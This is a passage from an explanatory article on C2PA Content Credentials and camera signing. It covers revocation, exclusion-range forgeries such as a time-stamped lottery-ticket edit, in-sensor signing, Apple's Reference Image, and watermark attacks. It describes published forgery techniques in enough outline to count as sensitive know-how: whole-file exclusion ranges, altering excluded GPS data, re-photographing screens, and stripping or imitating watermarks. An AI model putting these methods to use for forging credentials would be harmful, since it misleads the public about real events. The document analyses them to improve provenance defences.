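Single-use certificates also make revocation less effective, because each revocation stops only one forgery. Suppose a forger signs 500 pictures with one rooted phone, and fact-checkers expose three of them. If the phone had a single certificate, Google could revoke it and invalidate all 500, along with any genuine photos from that phone. With single-use certificates, Google can revoke only the three, because the other 497 have different keys and certificates, and nothing in their signatures connects them to the three or to each other. This protects anonymous photographers from hostile governments, but it also keeps Google from using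 the signatures to find a forger's other pictures.

Google could solve this by keeping a confidential record of which certificates went to the same phone and consulting it only after a proven forgery. But Google has promised users that it cannot link their images, and it would break that promise by keeping such a record. A government could also demand access to the record to identify a photographer.

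Google could also revoke in bulk, as Nikon did, by withdrawing every certificate issued to a vulnerable model while a public exploit was circulating. This would do far more damage than Nikon's revocation, because the Pixel 10 signs every JPEG photo automatically, whereas Nikon's customers had to apply for the feature. Google would also struggle to choose a starting date for the revocation. According to Keenable, GhostLock has been in the kernel since version 2.6.39, released in 2011, so somebody could have exploited it privately at any time since the Pixel 10 went on sale.

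Prevention looks more promising. A signing service like the one described on Hacker News would need a fresh certificate for every picture, and Google could cap how many one phone can request per day. Google would have to count requests without keeping a lasting record of which certificates they produced. A cap would restrict mass production of forgeries but wouldn't stop a forger who needs only one convincing picture.

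### Parts of a file that the signature leaves out

C2PA lets the signer specify exclusion ranges, which are stretches of bytes in the file that the manifest's hash does not cover. Anyone can change these bytes without invalidating the signature.

Some exclusions are unavoidable. A manifest embedded in a photo contains the photo's hash, so the hash can't also cover the manifest. *How to Hack Time, With C2PA* (Buchanan, 2026) gives a less obvious example. A PNG image consists of chunks, each with a checksum, a short number for detecting accidental damage. Embedding the signature in the file changes a checksum, which would invalidate the signature if it covered that checksum.

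Other exclusions are there for privacy. Google's Pixel 10 Pro puts a photo's GPS location in an exclusion range, which C2PA permits so that people can remove such details later. But anyone who can remove the location can also replace it. For *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*, the UMBC team changed the location in a Pixel 10 Pro photo, and Proofmode Verify, a validator that had passed C2PA's conformance program, displayed the false location without detecting the change.

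This forgery doesn't require a key, a rooted phone or any contact with the original camera. Someone could use it to make a real photograph of a bombed street appear to come from another city, a common form of disinformation even without AI. The team proposes using additional signatures to handle removal of the location, instead of leaving the location unprotected.

### The lottery ticket

On 28 August 2026, Buchanan photographed a lottery ticket and attached a credential with a time-stamp from an independent server. After that evening's EuroMillions draw, he edited the picture so that the ticket showed the winning numbers. He kept the editing crude on purpose because he wasn't trying to claim a prize. The credential remained valid, and its time-stamp still placed the picture hours before the draw. He published the result on 2 October.

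He had written the manifest himself, using the control over signing that he had demonstrated in August, and had set the exclusion range to cover the entire 3,995,383-byte file, which left no data to hash. Hashing empty input still produces a number, and it is always the same one. The camera app's key signed a claim containing that number, and the time-stamping server certified the signature.

When a validator later checks the edited picture, it skips the excluded bytes, hashes the rest, and gets the same hash as before, so every signature matches. The server isn't at fault either, because it receives only a hash and cannot determine how much of the file the hash covers.

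C2PA's guarantee that changes will be detected covers only bytes outside the exclusion range, so the lottery picture does not violate it. Neal Krawetz, a member of the UMBC team, had complained in June 2025 that manifests typically exclude a very large range. Buchanan added that a dishonest signer can enlarge the range on purpose. None of the validators he could find reported anything unusual.

A validator could easily reject a file whose hash covers nothing, but a forger could then exclude slightly less than the whole file. Buchanan warns that excluding even a small part can matter, because someone can construct an image file whose entire appearance depends on a few bytes. He first meant to recommend abolishing exclusions, then realised that formats such as PNG need them. He now proposes that C2PA list exactly which parts of each file format a manifest may exclude, and require validators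 to enforce the list.

A strict list of permitted exclusions seems the right fix. A PNG checksum is computed entirely from the data it accompanies, so excluding it doesn't help a forger. Excluding a GPS location could help one, and with a strict list C2PA would have to decide whether to allow it.

### Blank credentials and revocation by date

Buchanan does not discuss revocation in this article, but one can infer from C2PA's rules that his result affects it. C2PA says that validators can check manifests indefinitely, even if the certificate is later revoked. That depends on time-stamps, which are supposed to separate pictures signed before a key was compromised from those signed afterwards. With a whole-file exclusion, a time-stamp shows when someone made the manifest, but not when the picture was created.

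In the earlier example of the key stolen on 1 May, a validator that compares dates at least rejected everything signed after the revocation on 1 June. Now the thief can spend May producing blank manifests with genuine time-stamps and fill them with pictures in July or the following year. The validator will accept these as pictures from May, so revocation no longer stops new forgeries.

Backdating the revocation to 1 May would invalidate the blanks, because the thief couldn't have made any before stealing the key. This works only if the issuer knows the date of the theft and validators don't rely on a "good" reply stored during May.

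The owner of a rooted Pixel could likewise collect blank manifests while an exploit works and keep using them after Google patches the phone. They could also use one blank for many pictures, which would get around a daily cap on certificates. But a careful forger would use each blank only once, because forgeries made from the same blank would share a certificate, so fact-checkers could link them and Google could invalidate them with a single revocation.

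## 2026: new camera designs and the limits of signatures against deepfakes

Buchanan's forgeries worked because the Pixel's security chip signs whatever the operating system gives it. Two designs from 2026 move signing into the image sensor, the part of a camera that turns light into data, so that an attacker who controls the software cannot submit a forged image for signing.

### A chip that signs its own measurements

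In most C2PA cameras, the sensor sends its data over an internal connection to the main processor, which signs it. An attacker could replace the data on the way, as PetaPixel's *Researchers Come Up With Foolproof Method to Certify Real Photos* explains. In March 2026, researchers at ETH Zurich and partner institutes presented a chip without this weakness in *In-sensor cryptographic signature generation* (Cardes, Bürgel and colleagues, 2026). The chip combines a sensor, a hashing unit and a signing unit on one piece of silicon. It hashes the data continuously as it records and signs the hashes. The system then uploads them to a public register, such as a blockchain, where anyone can compare them with a recording.

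The design mainly limits key misuse, because software outside the chip can't submit a finished picture for signing. It also makes key theft harder. Cardes says in ETH's press release, reprinted by Wevolver as *Chips designed to help identify deepfakes* (2026), that a forger would have to attack the chip physically, which would take too much effort for mass production. This offers less protection against a government that wants only one forged picture and can afford to take a chip apart. Wrongful issuance remains possible because somebody still has to decide which public keys belong to real sensors.

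Felix Franke, who co-developed the chip, says in the same release that it hardly matters whether the people and technology that process the data are trustworthy. That holds for anyone who handles the file after capture, but the viewer must still trust the chip's maker and whoever keeps the list of genuine keys.

The prototype records voltages from heart cells rather than images, according to IOB's *As deepfakes rise, a chip could bring back trust* (2026), a press release from the Basel eye-research institute that took part. It shows that a sensor and a signing circuit fit on one chip, but not what signing millions of pixels per frame would require or how well such a sensor would resist a determined attacker. In July, DW's *How camera sensors and AI could help detect deepfakes* (2026) reported that a team in Basel, apparently the same one, was developing a camera sensor. Manufacturers would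 have to redesign their hardware to use it, whereas Nikon could add C2PA with a firmware update.

Signing raw sensor data also creates a problem because the data is not yet a viewable picture. A camera has to work out the full colour of each pixel from its neighbours, correct for the lens and compress the result. Each step changes the data, so the finished JPEG no longer matches the signed hash. A newspaper would have to publish the raw data or ask readers to trust whoever converted it.

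### Apple Reference Image

Apple's design handles the conversion on Apple's own servers. On 9 September 2026, Apple (2026) announced that owners of the iPhone 18 Pro and Pro Max could "prove the authenticity of a photo" by taking it in an optional mode called Reference. The system is separate from C2PA. Six days later, Apple (2026) described it in a technical paper. The phone makes a "secure digital negative", and a reference image is developed from it.

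Each sensor generates its own private key on the factory line and never releases it, according to Gregory of the human-rights organisation WITNESS. Apple certifies the matching public key. In Reference mode, the sensor restarts into a state where its firmware can't change the pixels, and it signs them immediately after capture. The iPhone's security chip, the Secure Enclave, signs the few values that come from outside the sensor, such as the focal length.

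Instead of relying on its own clock, the phone fetches a signed time token from Apple every 15 minutes on average. The last token fetched before the shot sets the earliest time the photo could have been taken, and a second request after the shot sets the latest. If a phone fetched a token at 2.00 and another just after the shot at 2.12, the photo was taken within those twelve minutes. Without a connection, the window is wider. A C2PA time-stamp supplies only the later limit, so it can't show that a picture presented as new is old.

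When the photographer wants a reference image, the phone sends the negative to Private Cloud Compute, servers designed so that Apple can't see the data they process. According to *«Apple Reference Image»* (Rechsteiner, 2026), the servers check the signatures, confirm that the sensor and the Secure Enclave belong to the same phone, and use a neural network to score whether the data has the physical properties of real sensor data. They convert the picture to a JPEG and sign it only after these checks. Apple publishes the servers' code for inspection but keeps the workings of the scoring model private. Gregory finds this secrecy defensible because publication would help forgers.

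Apple's design limits key misuse more than the Pixel's does. Someone with root access to an iPhone could submit an AI-generated picture, but its pixels would lack the sensor's signature. Buchanan's lottery-ticket trick should fail too, because Apple's servers, not the phone's owner, determine what the final signature covers. A thief who extracted one sensor's key would still need access to the matching Secure Enclave and a plausible score. Wrongful issuance would now require a false entry in Apple's factory records.

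Apple can also revoke a single photo or every photo from one sensor. In the earlier example of 500 forgeries from one rooted Pixel, Google could revoke only the three that fact-checkers had exposed. In a similar case, Apple could revoke all 500. Something in Apple's system must therefore link the pictures from one sensor. Apple promises only that no outside observer can tell whether two reference images came from the same phone, while Google promises that even Google can't link a user's photos.

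The drawback is that the viewer depends on Apple alone for the sensor, the factory records, the time and the final verdict. Gregory notes that all reference images carry the same Apple signature. Anyone who stole the signing key could sign any picture as a reference image without touching a sensor, much like someone who stole an issuer's key in C2PA. Apple can guard a key in a data centre far better than one inside a phone that the forger owns, but a failure there would affect every user.

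Gregory calls the capture method the most reliable yet for ensuring that a photo shows reality. His assessment draws partly on a briefing from Apple, and the claims about resistance to tampering come from Apple. Outsiders can inspect the published server code, but they can't learn from it whether the sensor resists a physical attack.

Apple criticises C2PA for attaching its record after capture, because viewers cannot tell whether someone interfered before the record was attached. The Pixel forgeries support this criticism. Apple's other complaint, that C2PA ties a picture to a device or person, applies to the Leica M11-P, which has an individual certificate, but not to the Pixel 10, which uses each certificate only once.

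### Deception with every key safe

A sensor that signs its own pixels will also sign a photograph of a screen, because light from the screen did reach the sensor. YouTube warns of this on the help page for its camera label, and Horshack's first Nikon forgery used the same method. Gregory points out that Apple's technical paper doesn't specify whether its fraud analysis checks for photographed screens, although specialist apps for verified photography have checked for them for some time.

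Photographing a fake also makes it harder to recognise by other means. In *Trustworthy synthetic visual media*, Jia, Yuan and colleagues (2026) compare programs that try to detect AI-generated pictures from the pixels alone. On one test set, a detector that had scored 79.4% overall recognised only 1.4% of fakes that had been re-digitised, or captured again by a device. A texture-based detector still reached 79.5%, so the problem may be solvable. But a forger with a good screen and a signing camera can get a genuine signature on a fake that many detectors will miss.

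Someone can mislead viewers without any technical trick by captioning a real, correctly signed photo of a bombed street as a picture of another city. A credential helps if the caption gives the wrong date, and Apple's two time limits help more than C2PA's one. A false location is harder to detect. Apple's system doesn't rely on location data, which protects photographers but means that it doesn't help in these cases.

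Forgers can also do without a credential, which for most propaganda takes much less effort than stealing a key. Taking a screenshot or converting a file can remove the manifest, and Jia and colleagues write that a missing manifest leaves the origin unresolved. Most genuine pictures online have no credential either, so a fake without one doesn't stand out.

If credentials become common, viewers may distrust everything that lacks them. That would make fakes without credentials less effective, but it would also hurt honest witnesses whose phones can't add them. Gregory recalls that WITNESS and its partners began building their own capture tools about fifteen years ago, partly because people were dismissing real footage from Syria as false. Signing cameras would have helped those witnesses, but if the public had expected signatures, footage from anyone without such a camera would have been easier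 to dismiss.

### Reversal attacks and watermarks

*Media Integrity and Authentication* (Young, Vaughan and colleagues, 2026) examines these problems for Microsoft, a co-founder of C2PA. It describes "reversal" attacks, which make authentic media look synthetic or synthetic media look authentic.

An attacker can try to discredit a real photograph by opening it in an AI editing tool and making a trivial change, such as erasing a pebble. The tool records in the manifest that AI modified the picture. If a website shows only the label "AI-modified", it casts doubt on the whole photograph, even though every signature is valid and every statement is true. The Microsoft team recommends that validators display the original and mark the edited area, so viewers can see that only a pebble is missing.

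In the opposite attack, a forger removes the manifest and watermark from an AI-generated picture, then signs the picture as a camera photograph with a certificate stolen from someone's device. The attack works until somebody reports the theft.

Young and colleagues concluded that conventional offline devices can't provide high-confidence credentials. The owner of an ordinary computer can change any program, including the one that builds the manifest, and use it to misuse the signing key even if the hardware won't release that key. They called the problem "relatively tractable" on phones because Android and iOS can detect rooting. Seven months later, Buchanan obtained certificates on a rooted Pixel whose attestation report showed nothing wrong. Their general warning about signing on users' own devices therefore applies to phones more than they thought.

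They recommend combining manifests with watermarks. An invisible watermark encodes an identifying number in tiny changes to the pixels. It often survives when a manifest doesn't, and a validator can use the number to retrieve a copy of the manifest from a database. The team worked through 60 possible combinations of results from manifests, watermarks and fingerprints (hashes that stay similar when a picture changes slightly). Confidence was high only when the file had a valid manifest that matched it, or when its watermark led to a stored manifest that matched it exactly.

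The requirement of an exact match limits the benefit. If a social network recompresses a picture, the watermark may still lead to the manifest, but the hash no longer matches and the result drops to low confidence. The analysis also assumes that a secure cloud service creates and signs the picture, which suits AI generators run by large companies better than cameras.

Watermarks can also be attacked. Young and colleagues report that researchers have removed them almost perfectly with little visible damage. Jia and colleagues cite an audit of one family of watermarks, which found that a single marked picture could be enough to remove or imitate the mark. An attacker who can imitate an AI generator's watermark can add it to a real photograph, which is another way to make real evidence look synthetic.

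### When the manifest and the watermark disagree

A picture can carry both a manifest that presents it as human work and a watermark that identifies it as AI-generated. Each passes its own check, because the software that reads one normally ignores the other. *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (Nemecek, He and colleagues, 2026) tested how easily this happens and whether checking both together would catch it.

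They generated 500 pictures with Stable Diffusion XL, an open image generator, and prepared four versions of each:

- no watermark and no manifest
- a watermark only
- a watermark and a manifest that disclosed the use of AI
- a watermark and a manifest that mentioned only an edit in a photo program

The last version, the contradictory one, involved no stolen key, since C2PA doesn't oblige a signer to declare that AI made a picture. The researchers made three more sets of contradictory files from pictures they had first compressed, cropped or put through a simulated screenshot. This brought the total to 3,500 files, 2,000 of them contradictory.

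The watermark was Meta's Pixel Seal, which hides 256 bits in a picture. The detector counted a watermark as present if it recovered at least three-quarters of the bits. It recovered an average of 99.9% from unaltered watermarked pictures and never less than 90% after the alterations. In pictures without a watermark, it recovered about half, as expected by chance. The joint check flagged any file that had a valid manifest with no mention of AI but a watermark indicating AI. It classified all 3,500 files correctly.

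The perfect score mostly confirms that Pixel Seal survives ordinary handling, because the researchers chose the watermark, held the detector and altered the pictures only mildly. They did not try to remove the watermark. They also did not test files with a valid manifest and no watermark, which a forger would produce with a stolen key and an AI model that doesn't mark its output. A joint check can't tell such a file from a genuine photograph. If someone imitated an AI watermark on a real photo, the check would also flag that photo as a fake.

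C2PA's Verify site did warn that the issuer of the contradictory files was unrecognised, because the researchers had made their own certificate. The trust list worked here, as it would now against the home-made Leica certificate. To avoid the warning, a forger would need to export the picture from a program with a trusted certificate, which the researchers expect would work.

A joint check is still worth having because it takes little effort and forgers are sometimes careless. Horshack made his flying pug image with Gemini, and Google marks AI content with its SynthID watermark. If the image had that watermark and it survived the conversion to Nikon's raw format, a validator that checked both the watermark and the signature could have caught the forgery, which passed the signature check.

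### Whether a usually reliable badge does harm

Supporters of Content Credentials don't need them to be unbreakable. Today, anyone with an image generator can make a convincing fake. To give it a camera credential as well, a forger needs a stolen key, an exploit or at least a good screen and some patience, and many won't bother. Credentials also help honest people even if most viewers ignore them. A photographer whom a government accuses of fakery can show a signed original to an editor or a court. In January 2025, the US National Security Agency and its Australian, Canadian and British counterparts published guidance in favour of the technology. As Nemecek and colleagues summarise it, the guidance says that C2PA strengthens attribution but needs wide adoption, and that it can't stop legitimate signers from making misleading statements. (NSA researchers later helped write the much more critical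 UMBC study.)

Critics such as Buchanan and Krawetz worry about the few forgers whom these obstacles don't deter, including governments with private exploits. A badge that viewers trust makes these forgers' pictures more persuasive.

To illustrate the objection with invented numbers, suppose a million photos carry a valid camera credential and 20 of them are forgeries. The credential is then right 99.998% of the time. But attackers use exploits to forge consequential pictures, not everyday ones. If 50 of the million photos seem to reveal an unreported military attack, and ten of the forgeries are among those 50, the credential is wrong for one in five of the pictures that matter most. A viewer who judges the credential by its record on everyday photos will trust it far too much in these cases.

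Young and colleagues argue similarly that as AI detectors improve, people trust them more, so their remaining errors do more damage. They don't extend this argument to credentials, but the same reasoning applies. Their advice to show the public only high-confidence results would reduce the number of wrong labels but make each remaining one more believable.

The strength of this effect depends on how people read the labels. The research on unlabelled pictures that Google cited for the Pixel suggests that people draw conclusions the labels don't support. Young and colleagues find that platforms display credentials in very different ways, and say it is not yet known how well the public will understand C2PA's security levels. The question is becoming more urgent because a California law, as they described it in January 2026, requires large platforms to show users provenance data from January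 2027 and makers of new cameras and phones to offer to record it from 2028.

The forged credentials described so far, from ElcomSoft's to Buchanan's, were all demonstrations by people who published their work. They prove that forgery is possible but are little evidence of how often propagandists attempt it. Propagandists have little reason to try while fakes without credentials still spread well. They will have more reason if the supporters succeed and audiences come to expect a badge, so a lack of known attempts in the early years is weak evidence that attempts will be rare later.

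The critics are therefore right about the rare picture that could start a panic or a war, but the supporters are right about ordinary disputes, which are much more common and where nobody would use up an exploit. A label could work for both if it named the device, said how well it is protected, and avoided words like "authentic", although a viewer scrolling past may not read that much.

### A publisher's signature

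A news organisation can sign a picture in its own name, whatever camera took it. This is close to the original idea, as Microsoft's early prototype certified news reports so that readers could tell they came unaltered from a trusted source. Broadcasters are returning to this approach. Kodera (2026), in the Japanese article *ウクライナで拡散するAI偽情報*, reports from an October conference in Tokyo that the emphasis has moved from exposing fakes to signing genuine footage. His list of steps for broadcasters includes signing at capture, using the organisation's identity and measuring how many credentials survive production. Many are still lost because specialist news-editing programs don't support them.

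A camera's signature is supposed to show that a device recorded a scene, while a publisher's shows that a known organisation vouches for a picture. A camera's maker has to protect the signing key from the camera's owner, who may be the forger. A publisher wants to protect its own key and can keep it in a data centre, where, as Young and colleagues note, the administrators have good reason to run the signing service properly.

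A publisher can also recover more easily from the theft of its key. It knows what it has published, so it can quickly disown a forgery, whereas Nikon has no list of the photos its customers took. After revoking the key, the publisher can sign its archive again with a new one. Unlike re-signing a camera photo, this loses nothing, because the new signature still means that the organisation vouches for the picture. The signature can also cover the caption.

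However, a publisher can be fooled or can lie, and a state propaganda channel can produce valid signatures too. A publisher's signature is only as trustworthy as its reputation, and an unknown witness with a phone has no reputation. For that witness, the camera's signature is most useful before publication. An editor who receives the picture can treat the credential as one piece of evidence, ask for the raw file and the neighbouring shots, call the sender and compare the street with maps. If the picture passes these checks, the editor can publish it under the newspaper's own signature, so readers don't have to judge the camera's key themselves.
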